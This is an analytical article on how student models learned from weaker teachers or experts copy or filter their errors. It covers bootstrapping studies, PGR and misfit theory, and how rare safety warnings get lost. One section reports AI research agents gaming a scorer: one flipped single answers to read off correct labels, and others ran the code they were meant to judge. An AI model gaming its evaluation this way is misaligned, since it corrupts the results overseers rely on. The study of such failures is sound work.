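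The expert contributes the choice of cues and the knowledge of whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In the 1979 paper, Dawes argues that people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites Hillel Einhorn's study of pathologists who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The pathologists' overall severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the separate features they had coded did.

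That regression was fitted to the actual survival times. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists a comparison with three pathologists, 193 biopsies and nine features in which the model was instead fitted to the pathologists' overall ratings. That model did no better than the pathologists. The useful information was in the features, and a student that copied the pathologists' conclusions would have missed it.

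The way someone codes the cues can even determine whether a model beats its expert. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, given five financial ratios for each firm. The officers got 74% right and their models got 72%. Dawes said this was the only published case he knew of in which the experts beat their models. But many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers.

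### Averages over many tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, people's judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, and the models of those people had a correlation of 0.64.

The gain depended heavily on people's expertise. Models beat novices by 0.11, people with some training by 0.05 and experts by only 0.01. The average value of $C$ was 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts, which would be expected if the model leaves out more of what experts use. The models also gained less when people had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.05) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.10).

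These comparisons have some weaknesses. Only 27 of the 259 tasks involved experts. Many laboratory papers did not report $C$, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero, so the contrast between novices and experts partly depends on that assumption. They also note that $G R_e$ only estimates a model's accuracy until someone tests the model on new cases.

Kaufmann and Wittmann's analysis was narrower but closer to working conditions, because it excluded studies in which people received feedback as they went along. The 35 studies they included contain 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The average gain was 0.07, and the model did better in 42 of the 52 tasks.

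| Field | Tasks | Gain over all judges | Gain over experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Other | 13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Psychology has the highest average gain from bootstrapping, 0.14, but almost all of it comes from one study in which eight students guessed other students' test scores. Models beat their guesses by 0.73 on one task and 0.67 on another. Without that study, the average for psychology falls to about 0.02.

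In one study in the "Other" row, four forecasters predicted the next day's temperature and rainfall. The models did no better than the forecasters on any of the four tasks. Forecasters work in a fairly regular environment and find out the next day whether they were right, so they meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

The evidence on experts is mixed. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error, the overall gain rose to 0.23, and models helped experts (0.22) more than novices (0.17). They warn that the corrected and uncorrected analyses use different samples and can't be compared directly.

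Even when a model scores about the same as the expert, the two can reach that score for different reasons. Under the equation, the model's gain from consistency can roughly equal the expert's gain from knowing things the model doesn't. An engineer who saw matching scores might wrongly conclude that the model had kept everything the expert knows.

### Broken legs

The best-known example of what a model can miss comes from Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the equation, which has no variable for broken legs because they are so rare. A *broken-leg cue* is a rare fact that an expert would act on but that a model of the expert has no variable for.

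Meehl still became a leading advocate of formulas, because people who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) collects some of the evidence, including a study in which Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked people to pick the winners of baseball's most valuable player award. They correctly told participants that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they followed this rule less often. Both groups would have done better by following it every time.

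Dawes also looked for broken-leg cases himself. The psychology department at Oregon had decided to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores were too low. In the first year, he secretly sent the admissions committee any applicant below the cutoff who seemed to have a special strength. The committee didn't rate any of them highly enough to have a chance of admission, because someone above the cutoff always had a comparable strength.

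More recent evidence comes from courts where judges see an algorithm's bail recommendation and can overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. An average over all judges would hide that minority, which is a reason to test each expert separately for knowledge beyond the algorithm's inputs.

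Dawes and colleagues go further and state that the part of a judgment a weighted sum can't predict is consistently unrelated to accuracy, which means that $C$ is zero in the equation. Karelaia and Hogarth's later average of 0.17 for experts suggests that this is too strong. Dawes and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions in medicine. In one, an intensive-care physician who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a standard scoring system did. They suspect the physician noticed things the scoring system lacked, and they recommend adding such observations, even subjective impressions, to the formula and testing whether they help. A later version of that scoring system beat physicians' judgment.

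This is good advice for common outcomes, but it is harder to follow when a precaution changes the outcome. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study in which clinicians predicted which psychiatric patients would become violent in their first week on the ward. The staff may have taken precautions with the patients they thought dangerous, and every attack they prevented would count as a wrong prediction. Dawes and colleagues reject this explanation for the clinicians' errors as speculation, and they object that defenders of clinical judgment need a new excuse for each study. That complaint is fair for student grades and baseball awards, where nobody tries to stop the prediction from coming true, but the purpose of a protective behaviour is to prevent the predicted event.

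The harm done by an unnecessary exception also matters. Suppose each of the server assistant's unexplained stops delays work by 30 minutes, and a justified stop prevents the 6,000-minute disaster from the earlier example. The stops break even if one in 200 is justified. An assistant that was wrong about 99% of its stops would therefore still save the company time, even though it would look terrible in a study of overrides.

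### Why a correlation barely registers a rare safeguard

Nearly all studies of bootstrapping deal with common outcomes. For instance, about half of Goldberg's patients were psychotic. Accuracy on such outcomes is weak evidence about a safeguard that matters once in thousands of cases.

Suppose the same expert, with $G = 0.9$, $R_e = 0.7$ and $R_s = 0.8$, rates the risk of each database change on a ten-point scale. On ordinary changes the expert knows nothing beyond the cues, so $C = 0$. In 1 change in 2,000, something outside the cues makes the change dangerous and raises its true risk by 3 standard deviations, about as far as a ten-point scale allows. The expert notices every time and raises the rating by the same amount. The model has no variable for it, so it rates the change as usual.

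Each dangerous change adds $3 \times 3 = 9$ to the total from which the correlation is calculated. Spread over 2,000 changes, that comes to 0.0045 per change. After allowing for the slightly wider spread of the ratings and outcomes, the results are:

| | Correlation with true risk |
|---|---|
| Expert who misses every dangerous change | 0.503 |
| Expert who catches every dangerous change | 0.506 |
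| Model, which misses every dangerous change | 0.629 |

Catching all the dangerous changes is worth 0.003. Removing the expert's inconsistency is worth about forty times as much, so the model wins easily.

If the model's better ratings save a minute on every change, the company gains 2,000 minutes over 2,000 changes. But it also suffers, on average, one disaster that the expert would have stopped, which loses the company 6,000 minutes. The company ends up 4,000 minutes worse off, even though the model is clearly more accurate than the expert.

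If the engineer recorded the outcome in minutes lost instead of on a ten-point scale, a single disaster would dominate the correlation, and the expert would look far better than the model. This only works if the data contain a disaster, and, as with the snapshots, a sample of 500 changes usually contains none.

Adding a variable for the warning sign, as Dawes and colleagues would advise, runs into the same difficulty. If the sign appears only on the dangerous changes, then in most samples of that size the new column is all zeros, and a regression can't estimate a weight for it. In most of the other samples, it would have to estimate the weight from a single case.

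A weighted sum is also the wrong form for many safeguards, because it lets good signs make up for bad ones, while an expert's stopping rule applies however good everything else looks. For example, a recent backup, a quiet hour and a small change could together outweigh a log that was reason enough to stop the work.

Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge a related limitation of the whole approach. Judging accuracy by correlation assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad, and they suggest that some of their results might change under a different assumption. For the server assistant, a missing snapshot is far worse than an unnecessary one.

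## How can a student do better than its teacher, and which errors does it copy?

A regression fitted to an expert's decisions leaves out whatever its cues can't capture. A large pretrained model can capture far more, so it could learn to copy its teacher exactly, including the errors. In practice, it often copies only some of the errors and becomes more accurate than the teacher. Researchers have found several reasons for this, most of which involve a filter that can remove good judgments along with bad ones.

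### The 2023 experiments

Most of this research starts from Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR) in 2023. They used 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles and a private dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Their models are long out of date, but later studies still use PGR and try to explain the original results.

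| Task | PGR from plain training on the teacher's labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | A loss term that rewards confidence |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | A chain of models, each larger than the last and each teaching the next |
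| Chatbot preferences | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on the conversations first, without the preferences |

The confidence term reached its PGR of nearly 0.8 when the smallest teacher trained the largest student, where plain training managed only about 0.25. It works by mixing the student's own opinion into the label. If $t$ is the teacher's probability for an answer and $\hat{s}$ is the student's opinion rounded to 0 or 1, the student trains towards

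$$(1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha\,\hat{s}$$

with $\alpha$ rising to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives a 90% chance that a command is dangerous, but the student thinks it is safe. The target becomes $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$, so the student now trains towards "probably safe". If the student was right, it has avoided copying a mistake. If the teacher was right, the student has lost a correct warning.

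The rounding also assumes that half the examples are a yes, because Burns and colleagues set the cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counts as one. This suited their language datasets, which they had balanced so that each answer was correct about half the time. They note that an unbalanced task would need a different cutoff, and some related confidence terms they tried did badly on very unbalanced data. A task in which one command in 50 is dangerous is also very unbalanced.

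They also counted how often student and teacher gave the same answer. After plain training, this agreement rate was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the student must have copied some of the teacher's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The confidence term reduced the copying further.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiments suggest. A future model will know a great deal about how people think, so human errors may be easier for it to imitate than a small language model's errors were for GPT-4. Their students were also trained on large amounts of human writing relevant to the tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out, whereas a model that surpasses people won't have been trained on examples of superhuman work.

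### The part of an error that gets through

Some of the filtering results from what the student can represent. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work this out exactly for a simple kind of student.

The correct answers to all possible inputs form a vector $f$, and the squared distance between two such vectors is the average squared difference between their answers. The teacher's answers are $g = f + e$, where $e$ is its error. The student can produce only the vectors in some subspace $S$. If the student trains on unlimited teacher-labelled data with squared loss, it learns the point in $S$ closest to $g$, which is the projection of $g$ onto $S$.

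Write $P$ for the projection onto $S$ and $Q$ for whatever the projection leaves out, so that $g = Pg + Qg$. The student's answers are $Pg = Pf + Pe$. Subtracting the correct answers gives an error of $Pe - Qf$. These two pieces are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

$$\text{student's error} = \underbrace{\lVert Qf\rVert^2}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{\lVert Pe\rVert^2}_{\text{transmitted error}}$$

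The *floor* is the error the student would make even with correct labels, because part of the truth lies outside what it can represent. The *transmitted error* is the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent and therefore learns. The teacher's own error is $\lVert Pe\rVert^2 + \lVert Qe\rVert^2$, so the student's gain over the teacher is

$$\text{gain} = \lVert Qe\rVert^2 - \lVert Qf\rVert^2$$

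The student gains from every error it cannot represent and pays for every truth it cannot represent.

When the student can represent the whole truth, $Qf = 0$ and the gain is $\lVert Qe\rVert^2$. In that case $Qe = Qg = g - Pg$, the difference between the teacher's answers and the student's. The squared size of this difference is the *misfit*. An engineer can measure the misfit without any correct labels, so under this condition the engineer can tell how much the student has improved on the teacher.

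Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had already proved a more general version. They allow $S$ to be any convex set, meaning that the student can learn any weighted average of two functions it can learn. This holds, for example, when training changes only a network's last linear layer. The student's error is then lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, and in their experiments the gain closely matched the misfit. They describe the misfit as the teacher's "erroneous knowledge" that the student doesn't take on.

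*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with misfit measured as a KL divergence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) relaxes the conditions and guarantees a gain of at least the misfit minus a residual, so the guarantee is useful only when the residual is small.

The regression models of experts from the previous section are students of this kind. Here $S$ is the set of weighted sums of cues, and the misfit is the part of the expert's judgment that no weighted sum can reproduce. For some experts, that part includes real knowledge.

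The theorems rule out such a loss by assuming that the student can represent the truth. If the server assistant judges odd logs perfectly, but the student cannot represent the sign the assistant responds to, then $Qe = 0$ and the misfit is $\lVert Qf\rVert^2$. All of this misfit is lost knowledge, and it is exactly how much worse the student is than the teacher. An engineer who assumed that the student could represent the truth would mistake this misfit for an improvement.

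A more capable student avoids this loss, but it can also represent more of the teacher's mistakes. Almost any student can represent a rule as simple as refusing every request that contains "kill", so in this model the student copies it in full. How harmful an error is does not affect whether it passes the filter.

### Two equally accurate teachers

The same formula shows why a teacher's accuracy poorly predicts how good its student will be. Li and Cai give an example with two possible worlds. In both, the teacher's average squared error is 5, made up of one part of 4 and another of 1, and the student's floor is 2. The worlds differ only in which part of the error the student can represent.

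| | Student can represent only the small part | Student can represent only the large part |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 5 | 5 |
| Floor | 2 | 2 |
| Transmitted error | 1 | 4 |
| Student's error | 3 | 6 |

The student does better than its teacher by 2 in the first world and worse by 1 in the second. With correct labels, it would beat the teacher in both.

An engineer might hope to work out which world applies by training some students and studying their answers. Li and Cai prove, with a separate construction, that unlabelled data cannot always settle this. Each input consists of three coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1. One teacher answers $2u + z + v$ and the other $-2u + z - v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so its answers are $2u + z$ if it learns from the first teacher and $-2u + z$ if it learns from the second. The correct answer is either $\tfrac12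 u + v$ or exactly the opposite, and the errors follow by adding up squares:

| Correct answer | First teacher | Its student | Second teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12 u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| $-\tfrac12 u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

The inputs, the teachers' answers and the students' answers are identical in the two rows, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the rows. Yet the better teacher in one row is the worse one in the other. Any method that uses no correct labels will therefore, in at least one row, be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps.

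Correct labels solve the problem. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many questions the teachers leave open, which can be far fewer than the student has parameters. But a random sample of labels can miss rare situations. In their analysis, the worst-case loss from a situation with frequency $p$ is proportional to $(1-p)^n$, the chance that $n$ labels all miss it. If a situation arises once in 2,000 cases, 500 labels have a 78% chance of missing it, the same as for the 500 practice tasks, so most of the possible loss remains.

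These results hold for squared loss and for students whose answers change linearly with their labels, so they don't cover most ways of training a large language model. All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic, and they don't show how often accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness in practice. Still, if accuracy can mislead in such a simple setting, an engineer has little reason to rely on it in a more complicated one.

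### Penalties and scarce labels

A large language model can represent almost any set of labels, including its teacher's mistakes, so limits on what it can represent only partly explain how it outperforms the teacher. Its training also matters.

*Regularization*, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, often helps a student do better than its teacher. In ridge regression, the penalty is a number $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression. In the paper's model, the best $\lambda$ for the teacher is the variance of the noise in its labels, times the number of input variables, divided by the number of training examples. A teacher with a smaller $\lambda$ fits some of the noise, and a student with a suitable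 $\lambda$ can remove part of it. If the teacher's $\lambda$ is already at or above the best value, no ordinary ridge penalty lets the student do better than the teacher.

They also describe two advantages a student can have over a well-tuned teacher. The student's penalty on weights may fit the problem better, by discouraging the ones that are unimportant. The student may also have learned things in earlier training that the teacher could never have learned, and need the teacher only to identify the task.

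A penalty doesn't treat common and rare patterns equally. Take a yes-or-no feature that appears in a share $p$ of the examples and never together with any of the other features. If a weight $w$ would reproduce the teacher's labels, ridge regression settles on

$$\frac{p}{p+\lambda}\,w$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a feature that appears in half the examples keeps 98% of its weight, while a warning sign that appears in 1 example in 2,000 keeps about 5%. The penalty would shrink an equally rare mistake by the same proportion.

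*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes a similar effect in high-dimensional regression. The student copies the teacher's errors on the patterns it learns and strongly damps them on the patterns it hasn't learned. A gap in the teacher's abilities also limits the student, because matching the teacher makes it discard things it could have learned.

A shortage of labels can have the same effect as a penalty. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student with the same abilities as its teacher, trained to the end without a penalty. This student can still outperform its teacher if it sees the right number of teacher-labelled examples. With too few it learns too little, and with too many it also picks up the teacher's noise. Too many labels can also hurt a student with more features than its teacher, although under other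 conditions more labels only help. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that Busbridge and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real language models, where adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

None of this gives engineers a reliable method. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight penalties and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but neither helped significantly. They suggest that their students were already bad at copying the weak labels, so there was less copying to prevent.

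### Correcting labels, and undoing the correction

Some students give the right answer on examples that their teacher labelled wrongly. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, illustrate how this can happen with photos of dogs, where a face is easy to recognise and a tail is harder. Suppose the teacher can recognise only faces. It labels a photo correctly whenever a face is visible and guesses when only a tail is visible. Many of the correctly labelled photos show both, so the student can learn from them what a tail looks like and then correct the teacher's wrong guesses on photos that show only a tail.

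In their simulation, 30% of the examples contained only the hard kind of evidence. The teacher guessed on those and was right 85% of the time overall. A student trained on 20,000 of the teacher's labels was almost perfectly accurate early in training, when it still disagreed with many of those labels. As training continued, it fitted more of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new examples fell.

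Their explanation for the decline is that an example has little influence once the student fits it well, so after the student has learned the correctly labelled examples, the wrongly labelled ones dominate the remaining loss and start to make its predictions less accurate. Oh and colleagues prove that the early improvement happens in their model, but they only observed the later decline. On altered images of handwritten digits, the student was 1.4 points worse than its teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. Results varied by a few points between runs, so this is weak evidence for the rise and fall.

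Burns and colleagues saw overtraining in much larger models. When the student was far stronger than the teacher, its accuracy at predicting chatbot preferences often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on that task and 15 on the language tasks. Finding that moment requires correct labels, though. On the language tasks, using the teacher's labels to decide when to stop achieved only about a third of the improvement.

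Stopping training early could also prevent the student from learning some of what the teacher knows. A rare valid warning and a wrong label are both exceptions to the common pattern, so a student that has learned the pattern may be unable to tell them apart. It would then learn both late, and an engineer who stops training before the student copies the errors might also stop before it learns the warning. Oh and colleagues studied only errors, so this is an inference from their explanation.

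Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute label correction to how the student treats similar examples. Their teacher can be as crude as a rule that labels any review containing "incredible" positive and any containing "horrible" negative. A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. But a student that starts with a good representation of sentences places a mislabelled review close to many correctly labelled ones. If it also tends to give similar reviews the same label, it can't fit the wrong label without getting the neighbours wrong too, so it predicts the correct label instead.

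This could help the server assistant's student with the refusals. A request to "kill the stalled process" resembles a request to "stop the stalled process", which the teacher carries out, so the student may learn to carry out both.

The same tendency could make the student miss unusual logs where the teacher correctly stops. If a dangerous log differs from hundreds of harmless ones in a single line, the teacher is right to stop only at that log, but a student that gives similar logs the same answer will continue there too. Lang and colleagues assume that mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours with the same true answer, and they require this only of groups above a minimum probability. Their guarantee about the student's overall accuracy can therefore hold even if the student gets a very rare kind of case wrong.

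### What Anthropic's automated researchers found

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve weak-to-strong training on their own. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing results and code, and reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

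The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data. Some also cheated. One changed one answer at a time to see from the score which answers were correct. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, and on mathematics tasks they found that the most common answer was usually right. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it caught.

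Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their method of asking for the model's opinions was too simple, and that those opinions were too weak to correct many labels. A single attempt with one method doesn't show that the approach fails in large models, but it is enough to show that a high PGR on a small model doesn't guarantee a similar gain in a large one.

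Several of the successful methods compare the teacher's label with the student's own prediction and give the label less weight when the two conflict. Two of these methods do this quite differently.

The first method had a PGR of 0.93. It searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that gives consistent answers when the two chatbot responses swap places, and uses that pattern to label every example a second time, without any correct labels. If the second label agrees with the teacher's, the example gets a weight equal to the higher of the two confidences, and if they disagree, it gets a small fraction of the lower one. The method then picks training examples according to these weights, so the student rarely trains on a label that conflicts with the one drawn from its own activity.

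The second method, with a PGR of 0.78, is the one that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4. It keeps every example and estimates how likely each label is to be right:

1. It asks the untrained student for its opinion in several differently worded ways, and uses the answers as a *prior*, the probability of each answer before considering the teacher's label.
2. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, using the teacher's confidence, the student's confidence and whether the two agree.
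3. It combines the prior and the teacher's label by Bayes' rule into a new probability, the *posterior*. If the teacher seems unreliable on an example, the posterior stays close to the prior.
4. It trains the student on the posteriors, then uses the trained student's opinions to repeat the estimate.

A third method, with a PGR of 0.75, discards half the examples. It gives priority to examples that have many close neighbours and to those whose neighbours share their label. It is therefore likely to discard a rare warning, which would probably have few close neighbours and a different label from most of them.

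On the chatbot task, this does little harm because either of the two answers can be the better one, and neither case is rare. Danger warnings are different because almost everything the student sees is safe.

### What happens to a rare but valid warning

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from Wen and colleagues' study. Suppose a student believes that a certain kind of server command has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and that it is right about this. Its teacher flags 90% of the dangerous commands but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands:

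| | Teacher flags it | Teacher does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged command is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} = \frac{180}{1{,}160} \approx 0.16$$

The flag makes danger about eight times as likely, but the command is still probably safe. A student that gives the most probable answer will therefore always drop the flag.

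If accuracy is the only goal, this is the right decision. But suppose missing a dangerous command is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever $100p$ exceeds $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of danger, so the threshold is $p = 1/101$, or about 0.01. For a flagged command, $p$ is far above that threshold, so the student should keep the flag. For an unflagged command, $p$ is about 0.002, so the command can go ahead.

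| What the student does | Missed dangers | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops every flag | 200 | 0 | 98% | 20,000 |
| Keeps every flag | 20 | 980 | 90% | 2,980 |

The teacher, which follows its own flags, is 90% accurate, and the student that drops every flag is 98% accurate. If a student trained on correct labels could reach 100%, the student that drops every flag has a PGR of $(98-90)/(100-90) = 0.8$, which is a high score for a student that never catches a dangerous command. Burns and colleagues used balanced tests, on which a student that always answered "safe" would score only 50%, so their tests could not have produced this result. PGR based on accuracy also leaves out robustness, fairness and privacy, which need separate tests.

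The two correction methods would affect the flag differently. A student trained on the posterior learns that flagged commands have a 16% chance of being dangerous. As long as it keeps that number, an engineer can later apply the threshold of 0.01 to make the student stop. If the other method removes most of the examples on which teacher and student disagree, the student may never learn that flagged commands are different, and changing the threshold later won't restore that information.

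The result of Bayes' rule also depends on the prior. A dangerous command is nine times as likely as a safe one to get a flag from the teacher, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 9. If the student treats a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm, it acts on a flag when the resulting odds exceed 1 to 100, which requires prior odds above 1 to 900. A student that doesn't detect the sign that triggered the teacher's flag might start with a prior of 1 in 1,000 when the true figure is 2%. Its posterior is then about 0.009, just below the threshold, so it drops a valid flag despite the heavy weight it puts on misses.

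The server assistant breaks even if one stop in 200 is justified, so the threshold falls to 0.005 and the student keeps the same flag. The student can use that threshold only if somebody has already estimated how bad the disaster would be.

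## Do safety properties survive when a student overtakes a weaker teacher?

A student can close most of the accuracy gap and still miss every dangerous command, so an engineer has to measure its safety separately. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun et al., 2025) measured fairness, privacy and two kinds of robustness. The student kept some of its teacher's safeguards but rarely improved on them unless its own training also included them. It leaked far more private data than the teacher in every version of the experiment.

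### Four safeguards in small models

The teacher and student both came from Pythia, a family of open language models. The teacher had 14 million parameters and the student had 410 million. For each property, Pawelczyk and colleagues chose a test and an existing method for training a model to have it.

| Property | Test | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Predict from US census data who earns over $50,000, and compare the shares of men and women | A penalty on predictions that vary with sex |
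| Out-of-distribution robustness | Judge the sentiment of sentences rewritten in another style, such as Shakespearean English | Random noise in the model's representation of each word during training |
| Adversarial robustness | Six language tasks, with inputs altered to cause mistakes | Altered inputs mixed into the training data |
| Privacy | Continue emails from the company Enron, and count how much of the real text the model reproduces | A limit on how much any one email can affect training |

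The safeguard was trained into both the teacher and the student, into the teacher only, or into neither. A result counted as a success when the student did better than its teacher but worse than a model of the student's size trained on correct labels.

| Did the student improve on its teacher? | Safeguard in neither | Teacher only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
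| Adversarial robustness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

Robustness to a change of style was the easiest property to achieve. When only the teacher had the safeguard, the teacher got 72% of the rewritten sentences right and the student got 75%.

On the altered inputs, an ordinary teacher scored 71% and its student did better. Adversarial training raised the teacher's score to 78%. The student's score also rose, but it exceeded 78% only when the student was adversarially trained too. When Pawelczyk and colleagues used a larger teacher, with 70 million parameters, the student didn't outscore it even with adversarial training.

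The "No" for fairness with a regularized teacher means only that the student was not fairer than its teacher. It was still fairer than the student of an ordinary teacher, which is a success if the aim is just to keep a safeguard. The gain makes sense because the fairness penalty changes the teacher's labels, and the student learns from those labels.

The safeguards were cheap. For fairness and adversarial robustness, accuracy never fell by more than 1.5%, while unfairness fell by as much as 60%.

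Burns and colleagues used a confidence term that lets the student partly override its teacher. Pawelczyk and colleagues needed a much lower weight for this term than in the original experiments. Their results got worse as they raised the weight, and they settled on 0.1 to 0.3.

The same pattern mostly held when the researchers paired the 14-million-parameter teacher with a 6.9-billion-parameter student, though they couldn't run the privacy test at that size. The conference version, *Generalizing Trust* (Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusions about all four properties.

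### Why the student leaks more than its teacher

| Share of the private text reproduced | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard in neither | 18% | 45% |
| Safeguard in the teacher only | 14% | 44% |
| Safeguard in both | 14% | 26% |

A teacher can demonstrate fairness and robustness because they describe how a model answers new inputs, whereas privacy describes the relation between a model and its training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained the teacher and the student on different emails and tested whether each model leaked the emails it was trained on. Protecting the teacher's emails did not reduce the student's leaks.

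Larger models also memorise more, and the teacher was private partly because it was too weak to memorise much. Even with correct training data and the safeguard, the model of the student's size was no more private than the small teacher.

Other teachers may be safe for the same reason. Suppose the server assistant never damages the backup system because it doesn't know how to reach it. Its records would contain no accidents with backups, but also no examples of handling them carefully. A more capable student could work out how to reach the backups without having learned to be careful with them.

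The method that protects privacy could itself remove a rare warning. *Differentially private* training caps the effect of each example on each update and then adds random noise. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are two datasets that differ in one example, the chance that training produces any given kind of model $S$ satisfies

$$P(\text{model from } D_1 \in S) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{model from } D_2 \in S) + \delta$$

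where smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. Take $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, and suppose a student has a 1% chance of learning to stop at a certain log if it never sees that log in training. Adding a single example of the teacher stopping there can raise the chance to 2.7% at most. That is good protection for a phone number, but it applies equally to a safety lesson that occurs only once in the data.

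### Confident mistakes where the teacher is unsure

A weak teacher can't correct a student on questions the teacher doesn't understand. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raised the worry that a strong student might exploit this. In its experiments, a weak model taught a strong one to be harmless. In some of them, a second training signal also rewarded the strong model for being helpful.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured how often students are confidently wrong in such blind spots. Each test item is a prompt with two answers, one of which people preferred. A model's confidence in the preferred answer is

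$$C = \sigma\bigl(\ell(\text{preferred}) - \ell(\text{rejected})\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability the model gives to each token of an answer, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.5, the model favours the wrong answer. The blind-spot measure is the share of the student's errors for which

$$C_{\text{student}} < 0.5 - \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |C_{\text{teacher}} - 0.5| < \tau$$

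With $\tau = 0.25$, an error counts if the student's confidence is below 0.25 and the teacher's is between 0.25 and 0.75. Osooli and colleagues call this "blind-spot deception", but the measure can't distinguish deception from ordinary overconfidence.

The experiments used Llama models and two human comparison datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Each teacher learned either by copying preferred answers or by reinforcement learning on human preferences. Each student then learned in one of the same two ways, but from its teacher's preferences instead of human ones.

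| Teacher's training → student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF: blind-spot share | Student variance | HH-RLHF: blind-spot share | Student variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying → copying | 0.2% | 0.014 | 2.3% | 0.025 |
| Copying → reinforcement | 1.9% | 0.016 | 16.2% | 0.041 |
| Reinforcement → copying | 0.6% | 0.014 | 4.0% | 0.025 |
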